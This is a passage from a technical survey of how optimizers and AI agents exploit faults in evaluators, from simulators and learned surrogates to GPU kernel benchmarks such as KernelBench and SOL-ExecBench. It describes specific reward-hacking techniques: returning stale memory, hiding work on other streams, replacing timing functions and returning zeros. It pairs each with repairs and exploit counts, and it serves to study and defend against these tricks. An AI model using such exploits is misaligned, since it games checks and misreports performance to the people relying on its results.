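Filters require less computation. Sigmund's 1994 filter averages the estimated benefit of adding material to a cell with the estimates for the eight cells around it. It removes checkerboards very efficiently, but Sigmund and Petersson concede that it is a heuristic, and that with such methods nobody knows exactly which physical problem the program has solved. Bourdin's *Filters in topology optimization* (2001) instead calculates each point's stiffness from the average density around it, and proves that the filtered problem has solutions and that finite-element approximations converge.

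Averaging removes nearly all of the checkerboard's advantage. In a checkerboard, a three-by-three block centred on a solid cell contains five solid cells, and one centred on an empty cell contains four. The averaged densities are 5/9 and 4/9, and with *p* = 3 the stiffnesses are 0.17 and 0.09. The checkerboard's overall stiffness falls from 0.5 to about 0.13, almost the same as for an even spread of half-dense cells. The filter also blurs the edges of the part and penalizes thin features that might have been useful.

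Commercial software now includes this defence. SIMULIA's *Settings of the Mesh Filter*, part of the manual for the industrial optimization package Tosca, describes the filter and warns that a checkerboard result is not a valid design. A worse remedy is to smooth the final picture, as many commercial programs did automatically in 1998. Sigmund and Petersson advise against this because it hides the checkerboard but leaves the false stiffness in the calculation.

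### Overflow and integration error

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to develop control software for the equipment that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the software sets the pressure on the two drums attached to the cable. A good controller stops the aircraft quickly without overstressing the cable, the hook or the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

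Lehman and colleagues explain that these controllers created a force too large for the simulator to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero. A whole number stored in 16 bits, for example, can go up to 65,535, and adding 1 turns it into 0. A simulator with that limit would score a force of 65,536 units as perfectly gentle, even though it would score 60,000 as dangerously harsh. Some of the worst controllers therefore received the best possible score, an extreme case of the heavy-tailed error described earlier.

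A simulator calculates motion by advancing time in small steps, and small integration errors can accumulate over many steps. Euler's method, the simplest way to do this calculation, assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each step. Karl Sims used it in the 1990s to simulate swimming creatures made of jointed blocks, whose bodies and controllers both evolved. The method worked well for ordinary movement, but some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

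A weight on a spring shows where the energy comes from. If *x* is its position, *v* its velocity, *h* the time step and ω the rate of oscillation, Euler's method gives

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + h v_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k - h\omega^2 x_k.$$

The weight's energy is proportional to $v^2 + \omega^2 x^2$. Substituting the new values into this expression gives

$$E_{k+1} = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E_k.$$

A frictionless spring would keep a constant energy, but the simulated one gains energy at every step. With a step of 0.01 seconds, a slow oscillation (ω = 1) gains about 10% in ten seconds, while one ten times as fast ends with about 21,000 times its initial energy.

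Halving the step doubles the computing time and reduces that factor to about 150. But an optimizer that controls the frequency can bring the factor back to 21,000 by making the oscillation 41% faster. A step small enough for every motion an engineer would think to test may therefore still be too large for the motions the optimizer selects.

In one simulator for soft robots, a robot's design determined how accurately it was evaluated. To save computing time, the program used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Nick Cheney and his co-workers found that evolution had reduced the robots to a few cells each. The steps were then so long that a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program corrected this by pushing the cells out, and the repeated pushes moved the robot along. To prevent this, Cheney's group increased the damping at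 the ground, set a minimum size and changed the rule for the time step.

Repairs of this kind sometimes stop the exploits. After Sims fixed the faults in his simulator, his creatures evolved many forms of movement that obeyed the laws of physics. A group of physicists working with William Punch to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms was less successful. The first search put all the atoms at the same point, where the formula for the forces between them no longer made sense. After the physicists ruled that out, the next search broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

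### Solar panels and a ray tracer

More recently, *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) used a language model to search for arrangements of solar panels that would collect more energy than a flat panel over one summer day in Boston. The model repeatedly edited a program that generates the panels' positions. The evaluator divided each panel into small cells, traced a ray from each cell toward the sun, and checked whether another panel blocked it.

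The first search found structures about four times as productive as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in the air. This was more a proxy gap than a numerical fault, because the score did not require the panels to be attached to anything. Brenner and colleagues added a check that every panel connects to the ground through its neighbors.

The second search produced high scores from stacked panels and slivers less than a millimetre across, which exploited an error in the program. When the gaps between panels were this small, the program failed to detect that one panel blocked another, so several panels could collect the same sunlight.

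After further repairs, the best structure produced 2.3 times as much energy as a flat panel. It beat an existing human design that used the same panel area by 2.9%. The improvement was real but much smaller than the early scores suggested. It was also measured in a simulation that covers a single day and counts only direct sunlight.

The repairs took expert time and computing time. A coding agent and a human expert examined the best designs, the agent wrote a correction, and the search started again. This procedure can remove only the faults that somebody recognizes. A slight error in the amount of reflected light would be harder to spot in a picture than floating panels.

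### Learned surrogates

A surrogate model can go wrong without any bug in its code, because it has to guess wherever its training data are thin. Suppose that a design parameter *x* gives a true performance of $2x - x^2$, which peaks at *x* = 1, and that engineers have data only for *x* between 0 and 0.5. The best straight line through those data is approximately

$$\hat f(x) = 1.5x + 0.04.$$

This line is within 0.05 of the true performance everywhere in the data, so it would pass an ordinary accuracy test. But it never stops rising, so an optimizer will increase *x* until it reaches a limit. If the limit is *x* = 2, the predicted performance is 3.04 and the true performance is 0.

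Parameters stuck at their limits are a warning sign. In *ShapeBench*, a set of 103 aerodynamic design tasks, Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues (2026) minimized the drag of an aircraft whose wing and body form one continuous surface. The reference design had a drag coefficient of about 0.027. Every optimizer converged on a stubby aircraft with at least half of its ten parameters at their limits, for which the surrogate predicted a coefficient between 0.003 and 0.004. A wing that short should have more drag than that from producing lift alone.

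Fazliani and colleagues then required a longer wing, but the search found another bad design. The predicted drag roughly doubled but was still implausibly low, and at least four parameters were again at their limits, though not all the same ones.

#### Penalties for uncertainty

Some surrogates also estimate how reliable each prediction is, and the optimizer can use this estimate as a constraint. One example is NeuralFoil, a surrogate that predicts the lift and drag of airfoils (wing cross-sections). When Fazliani and colleagues maximized the ratio of lift to drag without constraints, the search ended in meaningless shapes with predicted ratios of 400 to 700. They therefore required a confidence above 0.90, along with limits on thickness, smoothness and the wing's tendency to pitch, and maximized

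$$\frac{C_L}{C_D} - 500\sum_k v_k,$$

where $C_L$ and $C_D$ are the coefficients of lift and drag and $v_k$ is the fraction by which a design violates constraint *k*. Violating one constraint completely costs 500 points, more than any legitimate design could gain.

NeuralFoil now predicted a lift-to-drag ratio of about 360 for the best designs, while XFOIL, a conventional airfoil program, gave about 327, or 9% less. NeuralFoil's average error in drag is as low as 0.37% for ordinary smooth flow, so its accuracy on typical airfoils was a poor guide to its accuracy on the best designs. Errors in lift and drag can compound in their ratio, and these designs were close to the confidence limit, where NeuralFoil is least reliable.

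A confidence limit can also exclude good designs. In the straight-line example, a rule that kept *x* below 0.7 would prevent the very poor design at *x* = 2, but the resulting design would have a true performance of 0.91 rather than the maximum of 1.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, build the caution into the surrogate's training. They study offline model-based optimization, in which an optimizer has a fixed set of past designs and cannot test new ones. Their method repeatedly runs gradient ascent on the unfinished surrogate to find the designs it is likely to overrate. It then trains the surrogate to minimize

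$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[\hat f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\hat f(x)]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[(\hat f(x) - y)^2\right],$$

where *D* is the set of past designs, *y* their measured performance and μ the distribution of designs that gradient ascent finds. The last term rewards accuracy on the data. The first lowers predictions for the designs in μ relative to those in *D*. If α is too small, the surrogate still overrates unfamiliar designs. If it is too large, the optimizer cannot move away from the data at all.

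Trabucco and colleagues compared this method with others, including plain gradient ascent on an ordinary surrogate. The plain method's results show how much the danger varies from task to task (higher scores are better):

| Task | Best design in the data | Plain gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence that binds a protein | 0.439 | 0.977 |
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.518 |
| RNA sequence for protein production | 0.593 | 0.695 |
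| Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.0 | 1.035 |
| Body of the D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.874 |
| Body of the Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.293 |

Gradient ascent clearly improved on the data in four tasks, made little difference in two and failed badly in one, where its result was worse than the best existing design. On a normalized average across tasks, the conservative method scored 0.985, the simpler precaution of averaging several surrogates' predictions scored 0.852, and plain gradient ascent scored 0.750. *Design-Bench* (2022), which describes the benchmark these tasks come from, also notes how well simple methods did.

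The table probably understates the danger. Each method proposed 128 designs and was scored only on the best one according to the true objective, so the other 127 could be bad without lowering its score. An engineer who could build only one design would face a greater risk. In three of the tasks (the superconductor, the RNA sequence and the fluorescent protein), the "true" objective was itself a learned model, which may have its own weaknesses.

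Choosing the training data well can help too. *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026) compares surrogates trained on 500 shapes each. Along the path that the optimizer took, predictions from the surrogate trained on random shapes matched flow simulations with an R² of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement. A surrogate trained on realistic shapes from a generative model reached about 0.96. An inaccurate surrogate can make a search unproductive without overrating the final design. The surrogate trained on random shapes predicted a lift-to-drag ratio of 6.43 for its final design, and the simulation gave 6.62.

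### Checking the winner

The most direct protection is to evaluate the best designs again with a more accurate program. Fazliani and colleagues' running times show how much slower such a program can be:

| Design | Learned surrogate | Conventional simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 1.2 milliseconds (one processor core) | 0.5 seconds (one core) |
| Passenger car | 72 seconds (one core) | 90 hours (one core) |
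| Delta wing | 0.1 seconds (GPU) | 450 hours (one core) |

A search through 3,000 cars would take 60 core-hours with the surrogate and 270,000 with the conventional simulator. Simulating only ten finalists would take 900 core-hours, but this requires access to the simulator. In the car task, every optimizer produced a body with an unrealistically drooping rear, and Fazliani and colleagues could not check the predicted drag because the dataset's creators had run their 12,000 simulations under a restricted software licence and released only the results.

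Engineers also have to decide whether to feed the results of the check back into the search. *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (2026) describes a search for low-drag airfoils in which the selected designs were later run through a full flow solver, but the results were not returned to the optimizer. Returning them could have improved the search, but the solver would then have been part of the evaluator and no longer a held-out test.

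In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) let GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, change about 1,650 dimensions of a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that holds an artery open. With a budget of 15 simulations of about two hours each, the model reduced a measure of the highest strains in the stent's bends by 32%. Starostina and colleagues rebuilt and remeshed the design to check whether its score depended on how the simulation's mesh happened to divide the part. The design passed, as its score changed by far less than the improvement.

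They also tested an earlier design, which had scored 25% better than the original, in an independent and more detailed model that took 17 to 39 hours per run. This model included squeezing the stent onto its balloon before expansion, and it tracked damage to the metal. At the end of the full sequence, this design had 14% less strain than the original. The 25% and 14% figures come from different loading histories, so the gap between them does not measure the first simulator's error. The small budget of 15 evaluations may have helped prevent an exploit by giving the optimizer few chances to find a numerical fault. The agent could also submit only design files and had no control over the solver.

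A second solver helps catch designs that exploit numerical error only if its errors differ from the first solver's. For example, two programs that both use four-node elements would both overestimate the stiffness of a checkerboard pattern.

Another option is to hide the evaluator. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model agents 26 engineering tasks, including designing an electric aircraft. The agents could write their own physics models and make a few practice flights, but they had no access to the simulator used to test the finished aircraft in 34 conditions. Only one of 112 attempts reached the target score. Hiding the simulator prevents agents from searching for its errors, but it also gives them much less guidance toward a good design.

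Cole and colleagues checked all 2,912 trials in the benchmark for deliberate cheating. Removing the credit for successful exploits changed the scores of eight trials. Case reports lack this kind of count, but it is weak evidence of how often optimizers exploit numerical error, because only five of the tasks involved physical engineering, the final evaluators were hidden, and the count covers only deliberate cheating.

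Testing physical prototypes avoids simulation error, but their cost usually limits engineers to a few designs. The results can still mislead if the optimizer works on one specimen under one set of conditions. Lehman and colleagues describe how Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit directly on a reconfigurable chip to tell two signal frequencies apart. After 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly, but only at the temperature of the laboratory. It also relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip, and it performed worse when Thompson disabled components that had no connection to the main circuit. To prevent this, he would have had to test candidates on several chips at several temperatures during the search, which would have multiplied the number of tests in every evaluation.

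## GPU kernels that passed the correctness check without doing the work

A GPU kernel can interfere with its evaluator because it is a program and often runs in the same process as the program that scores it. A design for a wing or a bracket can benefit from a fault in the simulator, but it can't alter the simulator.

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and a kernel is the function they all execute, each on its own share of the data. To add two lists of a million numbers, for example, a million threads might each add one pair. Ordinary code around the kernel reserves memory for the output and launches the kernel. Launching a kernel only adds it to a queue, which NVIDIA calls a stream, and the surrounding code continues without waiting for the result. A benchmark submission includes this surrounding code, and many of the exploits occur there.

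### KernelBench as a reward

KernelBench's 250 tasks consist of 100 single operations such as matrix multiplication, 100 short sequences of operations that a good kernel can merge, and 50 complete network architectures. The evaluator checks each kernel's output against a PyTorch reference and then times both.

This reward is attractive because nobody has to know how to write a fast kernel to set a task. The PyTorch version defines the right answer, and the speedup measures progress. The speedup is also a graded score, so a search can build on small improvements. Skilled kernel engineers are scarce, and faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* describes a system that passes the correctness check on all 250 tasks, so correctness alone no longer separates the best systems. Developers now compete on speed, but a speedup is meaningful only if the correctness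 check is sound.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes code for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models first translated each KernelBench task from PyTorch into CUDA, and an evolutionary search then looked for faster versions. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that its kernels were 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. On the project page, Lange and colleagues reported a 381-fold speedup for instance normalization and a 147-fold speedup for multiplying lower triangular matrices.

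Sakana also released about 30,000 of the kernels, including more than 17,000 that had passed the correctness check, so outsiders could test them. Users on X soon found that one kernel, probably the one for triangular multiplication, ran three times slower than PyTorch, though it had been billed as 150 times faster. A user called main_horse helped identify reused memory as the cause.

PyTorch keeps memory that a program has released and reuses it, without erasing it, for the next request of a suitable size. If the evaluator runs the reference, copies the answer elsewhere and releases the original memory, a candidate that then requests an output of the same size may receive that memory with the answer still in it. If the candidate returns that memory without writing to it, its output matches the reference perfectly, and the kernel runs extremely fast because it does no work.

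Such a kernel can develop gradually. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) points out that a candidate can pass in this way without writing every element of its output. An ordinary bug that leaves part of the output unwritten would therefore go unnoticed and make the kernel slightly faster. An evolutionary search would tend to keep that kernel, and its descendants could write even less.

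Sakana AI acknowledged that its "AI CUDA Engineer" had avoided the correctness check "in a number of cases" and had found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologized to readers and said it had strengthened the evaluator and was revising the paper and the results. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, an article on the technology site Hackster, reproduces the company's response.

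The withdrawal happened in stages. In the first amended paper, still dated 20 February 2025, Lange and colleagues wrote that the memory exploit occurred in "a small percentage of cases". The best speedup in the paper's later experiments on triangular multiplication is about 4.5. In the abstract, they gave neither the 381 nor the 147 figure, but still claimed speedups of at least 50 for diagonal matrix multiplication and for fused 3D convolutions (sequences of operations that include a convolution over three-dimensional data).

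Sakana later removed those claims from its announcement page too, which now has only the title and abstract of a follow-up paper by Lange and colleagues. A November 2025 copy of the project page still included the 381 and 147 figures.

The median speedup stayed the same after the first amendment. The project page and the amended paper both give 1.34 over all 250 tasks, and 1.52 over the 186 on which the system at least matched PyTorch. A few false extreme values can change an average a lot while hardly affecting the median. If 99 kernels had a speedup of 1.3 and one had a false speedup of 120, the median would be 1.3 and the average about 2.5.

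### robust-kbench and the flawed tasks

For the follow-up paper, Lange and colleagues ran a newer version of their system on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels. It did far better than Kevin, the language model trained to write kernels, but much of the advantage came from flawed tasks. Excluding those tasks lowered the average speedup from 3.13 to 1.49, as mentioned earlier.

They excluded a task if its outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, barely changed with the input or the random seed, or were nearly uniform along one dimension. They also used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to find tasks whose PyTorch reference was inefficient. The exclusion list has nearly 90 tasks, and about 60 of them are there only because of an inefficient reference. The drop therefore reflects weak baselines as well as exploits.

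Lange and colleagues present two kernels as examples of cheating. One multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary matrix and runs 51 times as fast as the reference. The reference treats the diagonal matrix as a full one, so it spends most of its time multiplying by zeros. The kernel instead multiplies each row of the ordinary matrix by a single number. Its answers are correct for matrices of any size, but one line of PyTorch can do the same thing.

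The other kernel has a speedup of 124. Its task is to calculate a convolution, average the result over all channels, add a constant and apply softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive ones that sum to 1. After the averaging, each list has only one number, so softmax always gives 1. The kernel returns the resulting constant. Its source code still contains the loops for the convolution, but nothing uses their result, so the compiler can delete them.

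Neither kernel fits the definition of an evaluator exploit well, because both give the right answer for every valid input. The first was compared against a weak baseline, and the second solves a task that wasn't worth including. A kernel that returns stale memory fits the definition better, because it gives wrong answers everywhere except inside the evaluator.

The flawed tasks also undermine the claims that remained in the paper after its first amendment. The amended paper reports speedups of more than 50 times on tasks including diagonal multiplication and two fused 3D convolutions, and the follow-up lists all three as flawed.

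Researchers disagree about which KernelBench tasks are flawed, so an average that excludes flawed tasks depends on whose list the researcher uses. METR, which evaluates AI systems, removed 43 tasks from the benchmark's three levels. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains the benchmark, later kept some of those because similar redundancy occurs in real models. It repaired most of the others, for instance by moving a softmax that came after a global average, and replaced a task only when it found no repair.

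The new benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel on several input shapes and initial states. It also covers the backward pass, which computes the gradients used to train a network. The best forward kernels on the benchmark were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. Kernels for two of the simpler operations ran more slowly on shapes the search had not used, while one for a more complex network block kept its speed advantage.

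### Known exploits and their repairs

The following table groups the known exploits by the part of the evaluator that fails.

| Part of the evaluator | What the candidate does | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Output memory | Returns memory that still holds the reference answer | Keep the reference output in place until the comparison ends, or compute it in another process |
| Test inputs | Works only for the shapes or values in the tests | Test other shapes and distributions |
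| Tolerance | Returns wrong numbers that are smaller than the permitted error | Measure error relative to the size of the answer |
| Repeated runs | Computes the answer once, then returns a stored copy during timing | Use new inputs and new memory addresses for each run |
| Coverage of the timer | Does the work on another stream or thread, or after the timer stops | Wait for all work to finish, count threads, and accept only completed outputs |
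| Timing functions | Replaces the timer with code that reports a shorter time | Check that the functions are unchanged, or run the timer in another process |
| Precision | Computes in 16 bits and converts the result to 32 | Tighten the tolerances and restore precision settings |
| Rule that the candidate must contain a new kernel | Calls PyTorch's own routine | Inspect the source code |

Several of these repairs come from *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA benchmark that scores kernels by how close they come to the hardware's speed limit. Some agent-written kernels stored the answer during the correctness check, then used the input's memory address to look it up during timing. The evaluator now shifts the addresses by 256 bytes on every run. Other kernels returned an object that looked like a finished array but was computed only when the evaluator compared it with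 the reference, after the timer had stopped. The evaluator now accepts only genuine PyTorch tensors.

A kernel can hide work from the timer by running it on another stream, because the timer marks the start and end of only one stream. In one case, the candidate used a CUDA graph, which records kernel launches so that a program can replay them with less overhead. The kernel ran on a different stream from the one being recorded, so the first pass produced a correct output but the recording was empty, and the timer measured replays that did nothing. A programmer could easily do this by accident by leaving out one argument.

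Replacing the timing function is harder to excuse, because the replacement code has no use except to falsify the measured time. Python lets a program replace functions while it runs, so the evaluator checks for this by comparing the memory addresses of its timing functions before and after the test.

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* describes candidates that change PyTorch's precision setting for the whole process, which can also change how the reference runs. The paper's evaluator records the required settings and restores them before timing the reference.

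Another group of candidates contains no useful kernel. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes one that calls the existing PyTorch routine directly, one that calls it and then uses a new kernel to copy the output, and one whose kernel adds zeros and multiplies by ones. All three return correct answers but gain little or no speed, so they probably score well mainly when correctness alone earns reward.

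### How often agents submitted exploits

Most of the evidence so far consists of individual cases, but Lin and colleagues counted exploits across a whole set of experiments. Groups of agents worked in rounds on SOL-ExecBench's tasks, and each new round could build on the valid solutions from earlier ones. The evaluator and a language-model judge rejected these submissions:

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
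|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Work on a hidden stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Cached output | 67 | 1.6% |
| All types | 589 | 14.5% |

Using lower precision is the most common type and the closest to legitimate engineering. Practitioners often do it to gain speed, and Lin and colleagues allow it on some problems if the result stays within tight tolerances. If each submission appears under only one type, leaving out lower precision reduces the total to 330, about 8% of roughly 4,060 submissions.

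An 8% exploit rate is still high for a search that keeps the fastest result. If each submission independently had an 8% chance of being an exploit, a batch of 20 would contain at least one about 81% of the time. If exploits ran faster than every legitimate kernel, the search would select one in most batches unless the evaluator caught them.

The rate applies to these agents, tasks and instructions, and other systems could do much better or worse. It also includes only detected exploits.

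### Zeros that pass as correct answers

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, reported a fault in KernelBench's comparison itself in September 2026. The check accepts a candidate's output $\hat y$ if every element satisfies

$$|y_i - \hat y_i| \le a + r\,|\hat y_i|,$$

where $y$ is the reference output. Both *a* and *r* are 0.01 for 16-bit arithmetic and 0.0001 for 32-bit. If the candidate returns only zeros, the condition becomes $|y_i| \le a$. Zeros therefore pass whenever the correct answers are all smaller than *a*.

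This was true of four of the 60 tasks that Agarwal and colleagues examined at 16-bit precision, and of two at 32-bit. One of these tasks applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. Each output row must sum to 1, so its elements average about 0.0000025, roughly 4,000 times smaller than the permitted error.

Two of Agarwal and colleagues' own kernels passed the correctness check on this task with wrong answers. One divided each row into blocks of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each block separately. Each of the 384 blocks summed to 1, so the row summed to 384 instead of 1. Its elements were 384 times too large on average, but they were only about 0.001, so the errors were well within the tolerance. This kernel had a speedup of 1.741, and the team considered it their best result for two days. The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and had a speedup of 283. They investigated it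 because no GPU could move the data that quickly.

Neither kernel came from a system trained or evolved against the benchmark's score. Agarwal and colleagues sampled the kernels from language models and describe the exploits as arising without optimization pressure. The block-by-block softmax looks like a common programming mistake, in which the code handles one block correctly but never combines the blocks. Selection still affected the outcome, because ranking the kernels by speed put the faulty ones at the top.

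To catch such kernels, Agarwal and colleagues propose measuring error relative to the answer:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat y - y \rVert}{\lVert y \rVert} < 0.02.$$

An output of zeros has a relative error of exactly 1, which is 50 times the limit, however small the correct answers are. The proposed checks also limit the largest single error, measure how much of the output the kernel has written, and test properties that the output must have, such as softmax rows that sum to 1. The paper says any one of these checks would catch both kernels, but measuring how much was written seems unlikely to catch the block-by-block kernel, which apparently filled its whole output.

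Researchers had known about part of this problem since early 2025, when METR filtered out tasks with very small outputs. Lange and colleagues later did the same. The Stanford laboratory fixed some tasks whose outputs were near zero, but it also enlarged many inputs so that kernels would run long enough to time accurately. Longer softmax rows have smaller elements, so the larger inputs may have made the tolerance fault worse.

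It is easy to repeat the mistake of making a task's outputs too small relative to the tolerance. Agarwal and colleagues wrote 12 new tasks, and in the first draft of one, the largest output was 0.0125, barely above the 16-bit tolerance. After they rescaled that task's inputs, an all-zero output failed the correctness check on all 12 tasks.

### False alarms and language-model judges

Stricter checks can also reject good kernels. Agarwal and colleagues at first measured errors of 140% in three correct convolution kernels. Their evaluator did not reset the random seed before creating the reference and the candidate, so the two had different random weights. They found four of their ten measurement errors by running the whole evaluator on a hand-written kernel they knew was correct. A kernel known to be wrong would be an equally useful test.

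Some defences exclude legitimate techniques on purpose. SOL-ExecBench forbids extra streams, although a program can use them to run independent calculations at the same time. Lin and colleagues accept this restriction because they expect most large-language-model kernels to gain little from extra streams.

Checks that read the source code often rely on a language model, which can recognize suspicious code that no fixed rule describes but is less reliable than a test that runs the kernel. Lange and colleagues tuned three such verifiers to predict, respectively, whether a kernel would compile, access memory correctly and give accurate results. Their accuracies were 0.82, 0.80 and 0.73 on balanced sets of 30 kernels, where guessing would give 0.5. With so few kernels, the last figure has a margin of error of about ±0.16.

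They used these verifiers only to choose which candidates to test on a GPU. An accuracy of 0.8 is useful for that purpose, and the share of valid forward kernels rose from 55–70% to 80–85%. The same accuracy would be poor for a final verdict. If a judge were right 80% of the time about both legitimate kernels and exploits, and 145 of 1,000 submissions were exploits, as in SOL-ExecBench, it would catch 116 exploits and miss 29. It would also flag 171 legitimate kernels, so about 60% of the kernels it flagged would be legitimate. A judge designed to find exploits may do much better than these verifiers. Lin and colleagues report how many submissions they rejected but not how many of the rejections were mistakes.

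*When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, a programmer's blog post, describes a possible false alarm in a public kernel-writing challenge run by METR. The programmer added a standard tuning option to a kernel, which then passed all the correctness tests. The judge wrote that the kernel was legitimate, yet the system labelled it reward hacking and barred it from the leaderboard. The contradiction suggests a software fault more than poor judgment, but this is one person's account of their own submission.

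Language model judges can also find exploits that tests miss. In an audit for *KernelBench-Verified*, two models reviewed 453 kernels that had passed stricter tests, and the audit confirmed six more exploits.

### Exploits that nobody has found yet

After repairing an evaluator, its developers know only that the exploits they found no longer work. An optimizer discards candidates that fail, so the highest scorers after each repair will include any exploits the repair missed. The Stanford laboratory reports that new exploits keep appearing after it patches old ones and are often harder to detect. Some submissions to SOL-ExecBench stored a precompiled program as a long string of text, so reviewers could not read what it did. Lin and colleagues therefore have a person examine every solution before it becomes a baseline for the benchmark.

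Comparing a kernel's running time with the hardware's physical limit can expose an exploit even if nobody knows how the exploit works. The Stanford laboratory gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in 16-bit arithmetic on an NVIDIA H100. This takes about 137 billion operations, and the GPU can perform at most 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds, either it has not done the full calculation or the timer is wrong. Impossible speedups such as the 283-fold one fail this test, but a false speedup of 1.741 times may pass if the baseline is far from the limit. A legitimate shortcut can also beat the limit, because the limit is calculated on the assumption that the kernel has to do all the arithmetic.

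Veit proposes a more systematic defence, the kernel contract, which specifies exactly what a kernel must compute, which inputs it accepts, how much error is acceptable, what the reference is and how to test for violations. Whoever writes a contract must choose between absolute and relative error, and that choice might have prevented the softmax fault.

Veit applies this approach to the Sakana case and concludes that the kernels violated a contract to work on every shape, so testing unseen shapes would have exposed them. That explanation doesn't fit the best-documented kernels. The evaluator would leave the correct answer in memory for a new shape too, and the diagonal and constant-output kernels are correct for any valid shape. Veit's requirement that the test reject a deliberately faulty kernel is more useful here. Testing a kernel that returns unwritten memory would have revealed the evaluator's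 fault before the search began.

Veit also tested a way to check matrix multiplication during ordinary use. To check whether *C* = *AB*, the program picks a random vector *x* and compares *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*. Each check has at least a 50% chance of catching a wrong answer, so ten checks miss it less than 0.1% of the time. Errors small enough to pass as rounding still go undetected. On an H100, ten checks took 185% as long as the multiplication for matrices of size 1,024, but only 0.48% as long for size 32,768. A kernel that depends on leftover answers would fail this check, because no reference would have run beforehand to leave them.

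Another approach is to run the evaluator in processes that the kernel cannot modify. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs each kernel in the software that serves a real language model, then uses separate processes to measure the model's response speed and accuracy. Stale or cached results would soon corrupt the model's output and lower its accuracy. These measurements are also closer to the figure of merit, although they could still miss a small numerical error that does not affect the model's answers.

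## Re-measured speedups: baselines, timers and selection

A kernel can compute the right answer and still be slower than its benchmark score suggests. The baseline may have been needlessly slow, the timer may have measured something besides the kernel, or the kernel may have been selected because of a lucky timing. These problems can arise without an exploit, and they also affect code written by people.

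### KernelBench with a faster baseline

Zhang and colleagues tested seven language models on KernelBench in May 2026. Each model wrote five kernels per task, with no chance to run one, read the errors and try again. The fastest correct kernel counted. Zhang and colleagues left out three tasks whose correct output is always zero. GPT-5.5 had exploited this by returning zeros, for speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x.

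Their main change was to turn on a one-line PyTorch setting that the usual baseline leaves off. PyTorch normally multiplies 32-bit matrices on the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units. The setting switches it to TF32, a mode that keeps fewer digits and uses Tensor Cores, circuits built for matrix multiplication. This can make large multiplications up to eight times as fast, with little loss of accuracy for neural networks.

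They also required each kernel to give correct answers on the original test inputs and on three copies multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1 respectively. They kept the input shapes fixed because writing a kernel for one known shape is a normal way to gain speed.

| Model | Average speedup | Tasks solved correctly | Tasks faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 98.4% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80 | 90.7% | 51.4% |
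| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 | 89.9% | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60 | 87.9% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57 | 94.3% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 96.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47 | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The averages are geometric means, in which a doubling and a halving of speed cancel out. GPT-5.5 had averaged 1.43 under the standard rules.

Its decline had different causes on different tasks. On chains of operations that a kernel can merge, the faster baseline alone cut its average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests took off only another 3%. On single operations, the hidden tests lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the baseline then lowered it to 0.90. Zhang and colleagues also counted the tasks on which each change made a difference for at least one of the seven models:

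| Type of task | Baseline only | Hidden tests only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 16 | 26 | 0 | 58 |
| Chains of operations | 32 | 2 | 5 | 61 |
| Complete networks | 5 | 1 | 1 | 43 |

The hidden tests therefore mattered much more for single operations than for chains. Even on single operations, the baseline reduced GPT-5.5's average more than the hidden tests did (23% against 15%), although it affected fewer tasks. The thresholds were different, since a task counted as affected by the baseline only if its speedup was at least halved, while one failed hidden test was enough.

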